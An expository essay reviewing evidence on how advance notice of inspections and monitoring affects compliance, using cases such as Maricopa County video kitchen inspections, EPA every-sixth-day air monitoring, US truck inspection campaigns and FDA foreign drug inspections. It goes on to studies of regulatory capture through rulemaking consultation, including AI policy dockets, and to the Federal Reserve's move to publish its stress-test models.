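In May 2020, because of the COVID-19 pandemic, Maricopa County in Arizona began inspecting the kitchens of hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by video call. Inspectors arranged each call in advance with the person in charge. Most other food businesses still got unannounced in-person visits. Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, used these businesses as a control group and found that inspectors recorded 41% fewer violations by video than they had before the change.

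Notice and the remote format could each have caused this fall, since the kitchens knew the date and the inspector saw only what the camera showed. To separate the two effects, Makofske looked at five rules that inspectors check with a thermometer or a chemical test strip both in person and by video, such as keeping cold food cold enough. If a refrigerator is too warm, the thermometer should show it on video too, unless someone has fixed it before the call. Violations of these five rules fell by 53%, then returned to their earlier level when unannounced visits resumed.

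This is good evidence that notice alone lets kitchens avoid detection, though it doesn't perfectly separate the effect of notice from that of video. In the video inspections, the kitchen's manager took the readings and might have steered the inspector away from a faulty refrigerator. Subtracting one percentage from the other wouldn't give the effect of the camera either, because the 41% covers many other rules, including some that no kitchen could comply with at short notice.

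Makofske reports that the first call alone accounted for about 94% of the effect, and that the improvement had vanished by the time inspectors came in person. County officials had hoped that managers would learn from taking the readings themselves, but if they had, the improvement would have grown after the first call and lasted into later visits.

At the first unannounced visit after the video calls, inspectors found 28% more violations than they had before the pandemic arrangements began. The obvious explanation is that kitchens relaxed when inspectors were unlikely to catch them. In an earlier version of the paper, the estimated rise was 25%, or about 15% when each minor violation counted as a quarter of a serious one. The increase was concentrated in premises that served higher-risk food or customers and had poor inspection results in 2018. Premises with a perfect record that year showed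 little change, which suggests that inspection by appointment does less harm where a business has its own reasons to comply.

The rise can't be attributed to notice alone, because managers may also have relaxed when they realised how little the camera showed, and staff shortages in hospitals and nursing homes could have made kitchens worse. But in premises that had a second unannounced visit straight after the first, violations were close to their old level. That fits the idea that the first visit had reminded managers to expect surprise visits. The five measured violations showed no clear rise above their earlier level, although that estimate combines the first return visit with later ones.

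### Cleaner air on the days that count

Local governments also respond to a published schedule. Under the US Clean Air Act, counties must keep particle pollution, such as soot and dust, below national limits. A county that exceeds them faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose approval for highway projects. Because monitoring is expensive, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure particles only every sixth day, and it publishes the dates before the year begins.

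Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare air quality on measuring and non-measuring days around 1,193 sites that measured every sixth day. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on measuring days, a difference about as large as that between weekdays and weekends. Neither weather nor business follows a six-day cycle, so few other causes could produce the pattern. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared around 490 sites after they closed.

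The gap was much larger than average where counties had the most to lose. It exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap when pollution had been far below it.

A satellite can't show who reduced the pollution, because it passes only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and measures all the air above a square ten kilometres wide. Zou suspects that local officials coordinated some of the reductions, because they forecast air quality and see recent readings that factories usually don't. Cities were about 10% more likely to issue a warning asking residents to drive less and save energy on measuring days than on other days. But the increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, so warnings can explain only part of the gap.

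The gap came from cleaner air on measuring days. After a site closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have measured and hardly changed on the others. The published schedule therefore made the air slightly cleaner one day in six. But it also made the official record understate the pollution people normally breathed, which could help a county near the limit avoid stricter rules.

Measuring more often may solve much of this problem without secrecy. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Daily measurement would leave no unwatched days, but it costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for measuring every sixth day, according to EPA figures from 1993.

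### Truck inspections announced months ahead

American truck inspections provide some of the best evidence for advance notice. The federal truck-safety regulator runs four large roadside campaigns a year and announces the dates of three of them months in advance. *How do trucking companies respond to announced versus unannounced safety crackdowns?* (Balthrop, 2023) compares the two kinds of campaign using nearly 10 million inspections from 2012 to 2016. Firms that could comply cheaply and couldn't easily avoid an inspection improved their compliance before and during announced campaigns. Unannounced campaigns had no effect on compliance.

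Gordon (2022), in *Many Truckers Will Stay Home During This Week's Inspection Blitz*, a summary from the University of Arkansas, reports that maintenance violations fell by only 1.8% over the two months around an announced equipment campaign. When the campaign focused on drivers, for instance on whether they had exceeded their permitted hours, violations fell by 1.2% for just two weeks. A repaired brake keeps working after the inspectors leave, but drivers have to decide every day whether to stay within their hours.

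Large firms prepare for announced inspections because they can't take thousands of trucks off the road for three days, but an owner with one truck can simply stay home. In an interview in FreightWaves' *The 'ingenious strategy' behind most truckers' least favorite week of the year*, Balthrop said that about 5% fewer single-truck firms than usual were on the road during the main campaign, and that older trucks in particular stayed away. Trucknews' *Announced truck inspection blitzes make lasting gains, researchers say* gives the same figure, while Gordon puts it at 14–16%. Both figures suggest that notice let some owners avoid inspection, and their trucks were probably not the safest.

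Balthrop and his co-author Alex Scott still concluded that announcing campaigns was worthwhile. The largest 1% of firms accounted for 59% of all truck miles in 2016, so a small improvement by them can outweigh much avoidance by small firms. Inspections are also infrequent. Balthrop estimates that about two million take place a year for three or four million trucks, and that drivers often go years without one. As in the small inspection model, rare surprise inspections give owners little reason to spend money on repairs. A three-day campaign with 60,000 inspections raises the daily rate to nearly four times the average, and firms know exactly when the risk of inspection will be high.

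The improvement during a campaign is hard to interpret because the oldest trucks may be kept off the road, which would lower the average number of violations even if nobody had repaired anything. This bias matters less for the improvement in the weeks before and after, when most of those trucks are presumably in use.

The lack of any response to unannounced campaigns is also weaker evidence against surprise inspections than it may seem. Firms can't prepare for a date they don't know. If the possibility of a surprise campaign makes them maintain their brakes all year, violations will be lower in every week, and comparing the weeks around the campaign with other weeks will miss the effect. The two kinds of campaign also differed in size. According to Balthrop, the surprise campaign was a one-day brake check, while the main announced one lasts three days and covers both truck and driver.

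### An announced lesson and a surprise test in Minneapolis

In June 2002, Minneapolis began giving restaurants an announced inspection followed, within a year, by an unannounced one. The announced visit started with a long interview, in which the inspector asked the person in charge how the kitchen handled food and discussed its particular risks. The inspector then did a normal walk-through. At the later surprise visit, an inspector checked whether the restaurant had dealt with the problems.

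*Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* compares 343 unannounced inspections made before restaurants had an announced visit with 157 made afterwards. The share in which the person in charge knew too little about preventing foodborne disease fell from 43% to 30%. The share with a risk of cross-contamination, for example between raw meat and salad, fell from 20% to 9%. Restaurants that had no announced visit showed no significant change on either measure over roughly the same period. Four less serious kinds of violation became rarer in both groups, so the programme can't account for all of that decline.

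Because the later visits were unannounced, these results are clearer evidence of lasting improvement than those from Salt Lake County. But inspectors could decide which restaurants to visit first, and those they chose tended to be larger and to have more violations of several kinds. Restaurants that start in an unusually bad state often improve somewhat anyway. Food storage at the wrong temperature also remained as common as before, and dirty food-preparation surfaces became more common, though that increase could have been due to chance.

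The city combined notice with teaching, so the study can't separate their effects. A restaurant might have learned as much from an interview at the end of a surprise inspection. Notice may have helped mainly by ensuring that the person in charge was there for the lesson.

Public complaints about foodborne illness rose from 14.6 per 1,000 restaurant-months before the announced visit to 24.9 afterwards, with no similar rise at the other restaurants. The study suggests that larger restaurants attract more complaints because they serve more people. Size can explain why these restaurants had more complaints than the others, but not why complaints rose after the visit. Inspectors also encouraged managers to report suspected illness, which might have increased complaints even if no more people fell ill. There were too few confirmed outbreaks to tell whether diners were safer.

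### Drug factories abroad

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make medicines for American patients, and for years it treated foreign ones more leniently. *Drug Safety* (2022), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the FDA generally announced foreign inspections in advance and sometimes relied on translators supplied by the factory. GAO also testified that the FDA could give foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice, while its inspections in the United States were almost always unannounced. It warned that advance notice gave foreign manufacturers a chance to fix problems before inspectors arrived.

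The FDA had already tried surprise inspections in India. Chemjobber (2019), a chemistry blog, quotes an account by the journalist Katherine Eban. Altaf Lal, who took charge of the agency's India office in 2013, worried about company fraud and compromised inspectors. In December he got permission to make every inspection in the country unannounced or at short notice. The following month, two inspectors planned to surprise a factory in northern India on a Monday, but came on Sunday because they feared its managers had heard about the visit. Eban describes the pilot's results as immediate, but her account of striking cases can't show how much more the inspectors found than they would have with notice.

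A new FDA pilot in India and China, which began in March 2022, should provide a better comparison. According to GAO, the FDA plans about 250 inspections with at least eight weeks' notice and about 250 with 72 hours' notice or less, sometimes under an hour. By May 2024 it had started 114 inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 unannounced. Officials expected the final evaluation to take several more years.

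An evaluation of the pilot's first phase in India, completed in April 2023, found that unannounced visits caused some practical problems. Inspectors arrived at one factory that had gone out of business and another whose staff said it wasn't ready for them, and at two others they met inspectors from a different country's regulator. The FDA did not redesign the pilot in response to these problems. For safety, it sends two investigators on each unannounced visit, whereas most foreign inspections in the past had only one. Unless the pilot's announced visits also have two, any extra problems found on unannounced visits could be due to the second investigator.

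The FDA decided to expand unannounced inspections before that evaluation was due. Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025) reports that on 6 May 2025 the agency announced plans that could cover every foreign factory making products it regulates, including food. The FDA argued that foreign companies had benefited from a double standard and shouldn't be able to negotiate the day of an inspection. It also promised clearer rules for investigators on refusing hotels and transport from the companies they inspect. A senior official later said the agency had carried out more unannounced drug inspections in India and China in the 2026 financial year than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

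To support the change, the FDA said that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms had advance notice. But DCAT's *FDA & Foreign Mfg Inspections* describes a GAO report that found similar levels of deficiencies in foreign and domestic drug factories. The FDA's figure seems to cover food and other products too, so both could be right. Neither comparison isolates the effect of notice, since foreign and domestic factories differ in many other ways. Holding firms in different countries to the same conditions is a good reason for the change even if surprise inspections find few additional problems.

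### Why the results differ

Advance notice does the most harm when people can quickly fix or hide a violation and then let it return. The Las Vegas restaurants could remove many violations in about an hour, and most of the time nobody was checking. A longer warning would let them remove more kinds of violations, including some that take days to fix.

Notice can do some good when a repair takes longer and also lasts longer. Truck owners who hear in February about a campaign in May have time to replace worn brakes, and the new brakes will still work in June. Similarly, the Minneapolis managers may have remembered what they learned about cross-contamination. But durability alone doesn't justify notice. Announcing the truck campaign helps mainly because truck inspections are so rare.

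Whether the overseen party can avoid the check also matters. A restaurant can't easily leave its building for a day, and a firm with thousands of trucks can't stop work for a week, so both have to face the inspector. The owner of a single truck, however, can stay at home. An air-quality agency that runs its own monitors might switch one off when it expects a bad day. Mu, Rubin and Zou's *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* examines this possibility by checking whether monitors shut down on days with pollution alerts. Overseers can make avoidance less attractive. The system that selects American trucks for inspection is more likely to pick firms without a recent inspection on record, so an owner who skips an inspection campaign is more likely to be stopped later.

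The same site can have faults of both kinds. A drug factory may need months to replace a ventilation system, and the new one will work for years, so an inspector loses little by announcing her inspection of it. But if staff have falsified test results, they could destroy the evidence with a few hours' warning. She could announce the ventilation inspection and still visit the laboratory unannounced.

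## Studies of who shapes rules through consultation

A company consulted while an agency is still writing a rule may be able to change what inspectors will later look for, which could be worth more to the company than knowing when they will come. Critics fear that this leads to regulatory capture. To show that capture has occurred, a researcher must establish that companies changed the rule and that the change harmed the public, both of which are hard to observe.

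### Why capture is hard to measure

Suppose the city proposes heated cabinets, the restaurants object, and the final rule requires thermometers instead. The public record would show that the restaurants got what they asked for, but not whether they had pointed out a cheaper way to protect diners or worn down an official until she gave up a protection diners needed. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to know how many people would have fallen ill under the cabinet rule, which never came into force.

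Regulatory capture is sometimes easier to identify after a disaster. In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, Shapiro gives the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill as an apparently clear case, because the regulator failed badly and the companies it oversaw had considerable influence over it. He finds it harder to judge other cases in which an agency adopts policies the industry favours.

Influence may also come before the public record begins. In the United States, officials can talk to companies for months before publishing a proposal. Susan Webb Yackee studied these off-the-record conversations in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* and distinguished lobbying to shape a proposal's content from lobbying to keep an issue off the agency's agenda altogether. If lobbyists block a rule, there is no proposal for anyone to comment on. Lobbyists who shape a proposal may have nothing left to ask for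 once it is published. If the restaurants had talked officials out of cabinets before the draft appeared, they would have written in to support it, and a count of changes between the draft and final rule would have shown no influence.

Meeting logs record some of what happens at this stage. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec examined contacts between US agencies and outsiders over the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading for their own profit. According to a review of her study in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss each other's work, 93.1% of the meetings were with financial institutions or their representatives. The reviewer concludes that the period before a proposal matters far more than the period after it, and favours regulated firms more strongly. The log doesn't record what the banks obtained, and officials had good reason to ask banks how their trading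 worked. But if officials meet almost nobody else, they have little chance of hearing that a claim is wrong.

Companies can also lobby late in the process, when the White House budget office reviews major rules. Haeder and Yackee, in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, analysed more than 1,500 rules reviewed this way. Lobbying was associated with changes to the rule, and change was more likely when only business groups lobbied. Groups may choose to lobby on rules that are already in doubt, so this association doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes. It does suggest that closing an agency's comment period would mainly remove the part of industry's influence that the public can read, and leave the rest in place.

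### What happens to the comments

The best-known evidence that business dominates the public part of rulemaking comes from Yackee and Yackee (2006). They analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001, and found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments. Earlier studies had found little sign of such a bias.

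Businesses may have persuaded officials because they knew more about costs and practical problems. But officials who respond only to business will tend to correct rules that are too expensive more reliably than rules that are too weak, because the people harmed by weak rules have less success in pointing out their faults.

Skill in using the consultation process may matter as much to influencing rules as being a business. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* examines how US agencies responded to concerns about pollution in poor and minority communities. In a random sample of 182 rulemakings, local community groups and tribal governments were among the organisations least likely to get the changes they wanted. Agencies were more likely to make substantive changes when public-interest law organisations raised the same kind of concern.

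Individuals and organisations also send very different comments. James Goodwin and a co-author analysed more than 52,000 comments on five US climate and energy rules, in a study summarised by the Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group. According to *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025), individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests sent enormous ones, apparently meant for "packing the record" in case of a later lawsuit.

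The prospect of a lawsuit also affects how agencies reply to comments. Courts long treated an agency's duty to respond to significant comments as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary. About a decade ago, the US Supreme Court recast it as a procedural duty under the statute that created notice and comment (Levin 2025, *Yale Law Journal Forum*). An agency therefore has a strong reason to discuss the objections of anyone who can afford to sue, whether or not it agrees with them.

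In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (*Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory*, 2026), Alexander Love tested how often agencies change a rule in response to the comments they cite. He studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and counted only changes to the binding text, not to the preamble, where the agency explains its reasoning and discusses comments. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no responsive change. Agencies systematically cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups.

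Researchers therefore can't measure an industry's influence by counting how often an agency mentions it. The two-thirds figure doesn't show that influence is weak either, because a company may lose 19 of 20 requests and win the only one worth much money to it.

Many of the requests agencies grant are small. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* examines rules with large economic effects and finds that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, but substantive requests succeeded significantly less often. Agencies answered legal objections in the most detail but rarely changed policy because of them, which fits Love's account of officials preparing for court.

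Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied individual obligations, such as a single deadline or reporting duty, because one rule can contain hundreds. They used a language model to identify the obligations in 36 EPA rulemakings and match them with 70,075 comments. Of the 12,243 proposed obligations they could analyse, commenters had addressed only 684. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest.

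That gap may reflect differences between rules more than the effect of comments, because controversial rules attract more comments and may change more anyway. Within the same rule, the odds of revision were about 1.5 times as high for heavily discussed obligations, but the data were compatible with anything from slightly lower odds to nearly triple the odds. The agency revised obligations about as often when somebody supported them (68%) as when somebody opposed them (62%). On these figures, about nine in ten revised obligations, or more, had drawn no matching comment.

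Fan and Yao suggest that White House review, lawsuits and the agency's own reconsideration drive most revisions. Private lobbying could be another cause. The result also depends on which comments they could read. Only about a third of the comments on these rules were in a usable form, and many organisations send theirs as attachments. The analysis includes just 1,634 attachments, so some revisions that seem unconnected to any comment may have come from a trade association's long attachment that was left out.

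They also found that organisations dominated the discussion of 13 of the 15 obligations that received only editorial changes, compared with 57 of the 100 that changed in substance. This seems to conflict with the idea that organisations win the important changes. But the researchers had to guess from each comment's title whether an organisation had sent it. Under a stricter method, organisations were in the majority on only four obligations, too few for a comparison.

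### Burying the agency in information

Companies can also gain control of a decision by giving the agency too much information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls this information capture. She blames the US Congress and the courts for failing to make participants filter what they submit. Companies have an incentive to submit too much, because they risk little by adding another hundred pages and may regret leaving out a point they later want to raise in court.

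Suppose ten companies each file 300 pages on a hygiene rule. An official who reads 50 pages a day needs 60 working days to read them all. A volunteer from the diners' association who reads ten pages a day will have read a fifth of the material by then. Even if every page is accurate, only the companies and perhaps the official can follow the argument, and the official may depend on the companies to explain it. Wagner wrote in a 2011 version of the article that decisions become obscure to all but the best-informed insiders.

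In the earlier model of the restaurants' deadline, the city couldn't believe a precise answer. Here the city may believe every comment it reads and still lose control, because nobody without a large staff can check the comments. More consultation can make this worse. If the city responds to complaints about secrecy by inviting longer comments and holding more rounds, the companies can take part in all of them, while the diners' association may drop out. A short summary at the front of each comment, with a strict page limit, would help the association more than another round.

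### Letting the parties negotiate the rule

In the 1980s, US agencies began trying negotiated rulemaking as a remedy for long disputes over rules, and Congress endorsed the method in a 1990 statute. The agency brings companies, public-interest groups and other affected parties together in a committee to agree on a draft rule. It then publishes the draft for comment in the usual way and keeps the final decision. This goes further than consultation because the agency is under pressure to keep to the deal.

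Supporters expected negotiated rules to be quicker to write and less likely to end in court. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997) and found that EPA's negotiated rules took only slightly less time than its other rules. Half of the 12 he examined led to lawsuits, compared with about a quarter of the agency's significant rules overall. The sample was small, and agencies don't choose rules for negotiation at random. But Coglianese also explained the disappointing results, arguing that negotiation creates new things to fight over, such as who gets a seat and whether the final rule matches the agreement.

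Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin replied in 2000 with interviews of participants in eight negotiated and six conventional EPA rulemakings. Participants in the negotiated rulemakings rated both the process and the resulting rule higher, and said they had learned more. Langbein and Kerwin argued that speed and lawsuits are too narrow a test of whether negotiation works.

Coglianese objected that a rule isn't good just because the participants are satisfied, and this objection is particularly strong where capture is a concern. A company will be satisfied with a negotiation if it learned a lot and helped improve the rule, but also if it got the rule weakened. The interviews are better evidence that people value being heard, which the Vietnamese trial also supports, than that the rules they agreed on were good.

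### Who brings evidence to AI rulemaking

AI companies know far more about their models than any agency does, so information capture seems a serious risk in AI policy. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in the sources that commenters cite. Regulators care about such material. Tran and colleagues describe a survey of 115 former EPA officials, in which respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

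They searched the US government's official record of rules and notices for AI terms and kept 40 dockets from ten federal agencies. A docket holds a proposed rule or a request for information together with the public's replies. Each one had to be strongly related to AI and to have led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The search produced 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, as well as copies from mass campaigns and files without readable text, which left 2,664.

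The researchers then used a language model to pair each sentence that cited a source with the matching link, footnote or reference. People had marked up 101 documents by hand as a check. The model found about 90% of the citing sentences in the test data, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and sorted the commenters into six groups. Their statistical model compared comments of equal length and accounted for some organisations commenting repeatedly and some dockets inviting more citations than others.

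| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Business | 1 |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length would have cited nearly ten. Businesses relied mostly on websites, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses. Companies may leave the legal argument to their associations, and the figure for business alone somewhat understates what industry as a whole submits.

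Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. Their results do count against one version of it, in which companies flood agencies with studies that nobody else can match. But Wagner was concerned about volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes that difference. In Tran and colleagues' model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a business comment twice as long as a university's would cite about as many sources. For research at least, length doesn't seem to reverse the result, since businesses were the largest group of commenters and still cited only 748 research works in total, compared with 1,146 from universities and 1,302 from civil society.

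Citations are also an incomplete measure of information. A developer might write that a proposed test would take its engineers six weeks per model, and give figures from its own records. No outsider could supply that information, but if the comment cited no sources, the study would record it as having no evidence. The study also left out reports that commenters appended to their submissions.

Above all, the study measures the evidence that commenters supply, not its effect. It can't show what officials read or believed. They could have ignored ten journal articles and acted on one unsupported warning that a requirement would drive companies abroad. Many of the 40 dockets haven't led to a regulation, so there is often no final text to check for anyone's influence. Companies also reach officials through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress, none of which appears in a docket.

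The findings on self-citation are more useful in practice to an agency. Of 779 commenters, 56% cited work by their own organisation at least once, but 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all 3,817 self-citations. These 38 included 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed, made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities. Preprints are normal in AI research and made up 42% of all research citations, so citing them is no sign of bad faith. But an official may not notice that several apparently independent sources come from the organisation citing them. Agencies could ask every commenter to mark the sources it wrote or paid for.

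### What AI policy experts see outside the docket

Wei and colleagues studied influence that leaves no public record by interviewing people who had watched it happen. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups, mainly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that builds general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a list of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

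| Mechanism | Interviews that named it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding and shaping the research that officials rely on |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts, or releasing only favourable ones |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials deferring to admired executives and engineers |
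| Media capture | 7 | Shaping how journalists cover AI |

Companies can set the agenda without making false claims. One former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. Officials who accept a debate on those terms may spend their time on how to measure a risk and never decide whether anyone should be allowed to take it. An expert at a European think tank thought the earliest stage, before anyone has drafted a proposal, might matter most because it determines the shape of the law. This is consistent with the research on US rulemaking in general.

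Only one interviewee mentioned information overload, the mechanism closest to Wagner's information capture. Nine described the opposite problem, companies withholding information. If the nine are right, an agency worried about AI companies should focus less on limiting the length of their comments and more on gaining the power to demand particular documents.

These counts show how many experts thought a mechanism important, not how often companies use it or whether it works. The printed list may also have prompted people to mention things they would not have raised themselves. Most interviewees did not think capture had already happened in US policy on general-purpose AI, although many disliked how much influence the industry had. When they described what capture would look like, most feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors.

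The interviewees also disagreed about what regulation should achieve. They named 14 goals, and preventing harm was the only one nearly all of them shared. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture requires an outcome against the public interest, so people who rank innovation and safety differently can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it was capture.

### Counting tactics or outcomes

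A later project led from Trinity College Dublin, with a co-author at the University of Edinburgh and others elsewhere, used a much broader approach. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, private meetings and political donations;
- conflicting involvement, such as officials moving to industry jobs or owning shares in companies they regulate;
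- market influence, such as a dominant company setting standards for everyone;
- elusion of law, which includes breaking laws, reading them in self-serving ways and retaliating against whistleblowers;
- influence on knowledge and public debate, from funding research to exaggerating what a product can do.

They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The argument that most often accompanied them was that regulation stifles innovation. Outside the category of public debate, the most frequent mechanisms were companies disregarding existing laws or interpreting them in contentious ways.

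It's questionable whether breaking a law belongs in a count of capture, since a company can break a law without having any influence over the regulator that enforces it. Birhane and colleagues reply, in effect, that when large companies repeatedly ignore copyright or privacy law and authorities don't stop them, the companies' own practice becomes the rule. That may be true where regulators have given up under industry pressure. But a regulator may also be short of staff or still preparing its case, and a news report of a violation seldom shows why the regulator hasn't acted.

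Two hypothetical cases show how the definitions differ. Suppose an AI company runs advertisements against a proposed testing rule, and the legislature passes the rule unchanged. Under the taxonomy, the campaign would be an instance of a capture mechanism. Wei and colleagues would not call it capture, because the company did not get an outcome that harmed the public. Now suppose legislators weaken the rule because they have come to see AI as the industry does, although no company asked them to. If the public is worse off, this could be capture for Wei and colleagues, and the taxonomy lists governments adopting the industry's framing. Carpenter and Moss would not count it as capture, because they apply a stricter test of intent.

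The figure of 249 is therefore a count of reported tactics, not of captured policies. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish the extent of capture or whether the tactics affected any regulation. Their call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency also relies on other work they cite, including a complaint that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI grew weaker with each draft.

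The counts also depend on the choice of articles and on the labellers' judgement. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that researchers had shared among themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 from Reuters. Two people labelled each article separately before discussing it. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. They agreed on a final set of labels after discussion, but another pair might have agreed on a different set. The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist for someone investigating a particular rule than as a measure of how much capture there is.

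### Capture as an argument against regulation

Using the word "capture" loosely is a problem because opponents of regulation use it too. Stigler wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Someone who takes this literally will conclude that any new AI regulator would end up serving AI companies, and that it would be better not to have one. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the same sentence in a discussion of technology companies, but cautions that it doesn't mean all regulation is futile or malign.

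*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator partly because of the risk of capture. It adds that the many established groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry, could also press a regulator to act in their favour, a point that studies of AI companies' influence tend to leave out. A rule that bans AI systems from giving legal advice, for example, might protect the public from bad advice or protect lawyers from competition. An agency that consulted lawyers but not AI companies would be open to capture by the lawyers.

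Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from companies and investors who would gain if the proposed rule failed. They also cite Adler's 2021 study of Boston, where talk of regulatory capture helped to legitimise deregulating the city's ride-for-hire industry. But an accuser's self-interest doesn't make the accusation false. Suppose a licence to release AI models costs $5 million a year. A developer with revenue in the billions could easily pay the fee and might welcome it, while a start-up with $10 million in funding could not pay it for long. The start-up's investors would be right to complain, even though they would profit if the fee were dropped.

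But their complaint is about the fee, and the legislature could answer it by charging small developers less. The complaint would justify dropping the licence only if the licence still did more harm than good after such changes. Opponents who want no rule at all should also have to meet the standard they apply to others, by showing that the public would be better off without one. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed expected AI companies to seek weaker rules more often than stricter ones. If a company persuades a legislature to do nothing and the public suffers as a result, that is also capture under their definition, though there is no rule to study.

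## Case records from banking, mining, car testing and nuclear inspection

Comment files and lobbying records rarely show what a company does with information from its overseer. Case records sometimes do, because lawsuits and accident inquiries can force people to hand over documents and testify. Case records also show officials arguing with each other about how much to reveal, as they have at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed).

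### How the Fed's stress test works

Every year the Fed estimates whether large banks could survive a severe recession. A bank absorbs losses with its capital, roughly the money its shareholders have invested plus the profits it has kept. If the capital runs out, the bank's lenders and depositors, and perhaps the government, bear the remaining losses.

The Fed's stress test starts with a hypothetical recession. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Fed feeds the scenario and data on each bank's loans and investments into 21 models, which project the bank's income and losses over nine quarters.

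The result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. Suppose a bank's capital equals 12% of its risk-weighted assets, and the models project that the recession would reduce this to 9%. The Fed adds a year of planned dividends, say half a point, to the three-point fall and sets the bank's "stress capital buffer" at 3.5%. The bank needs this on top of a basic minimum of 4.5%, and the largest banks need more. A bank that falls below the total faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, each percentage point of buffer requires $10 billion of capital.

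For years the Fed published its stress-test scenario each February but kept most details of the models secret. It tested balance sheets as of 31 December, so by February banks could no longer change them to suit the scenario. The models change less from year to year, so a bank that knew them could adjust well in advance. In 2019 the Fed declined to publish them in full because banks might change their businesses to get better results without reducing their risks.

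Suppose the Fed's models project losses of 5% on both office and warehouse loans, but a bank estimates from its own records that it would lose 9% on offices. Office loans also pay more interest. If the bank knows the Fed's figures, it can replace warehouse loans with office loans and earn more without needing a larger buffer, though it would lose more in a real recession. Secrecy prevents this kind of gaming in Leitner and Williams's model.

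### From a lawsuit to a final rule

On 23 December 2024, the Fed announced it would propose opening the models to public comment. Five business associations sued it the next day. The lead plaintiff, the Bank Policy Institute (2024), welcomed the announcement but explained that the deadline for challenging some of the Fed's older policies was two months away.

The associations suing the Federal Reserve argued that it had to put its stress-test models and scenarios through notice and comment, because they determine how much capital a bank must hold and so work as binding rules. They didn't ask the court to end the tests. They also complained that requirements could jump by billions of dollars from one year to the next for no evident reason, so banks held extra capital to protect against the next jump. In May 2025 the court paused the case while the Fed consulted, according to the U.S. Chamber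 of Commerce's *Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve*.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published the equations, variables and coefficients of its stress test models. In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), it also proposed to publish full documentation every year, and to invite and answer comments before making any material change to a model. It would publish each draft scenario by 15 October and allow at least 30 days for comments.

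Publishing the scenario in October would have given banks more than two months to rearrange their loans before 31 December, so the Fed proposed to test their balance sheets as of 30 September. Banks could then comment on the scenario only after it was too late to change the balance sheets being tested. The drawback is that the data would be three months older. The Fed also proposed to choose the date for its separate shock to trading positions from any point in the previous year, which would make it harder for a bank to hold safer positions just for the test.

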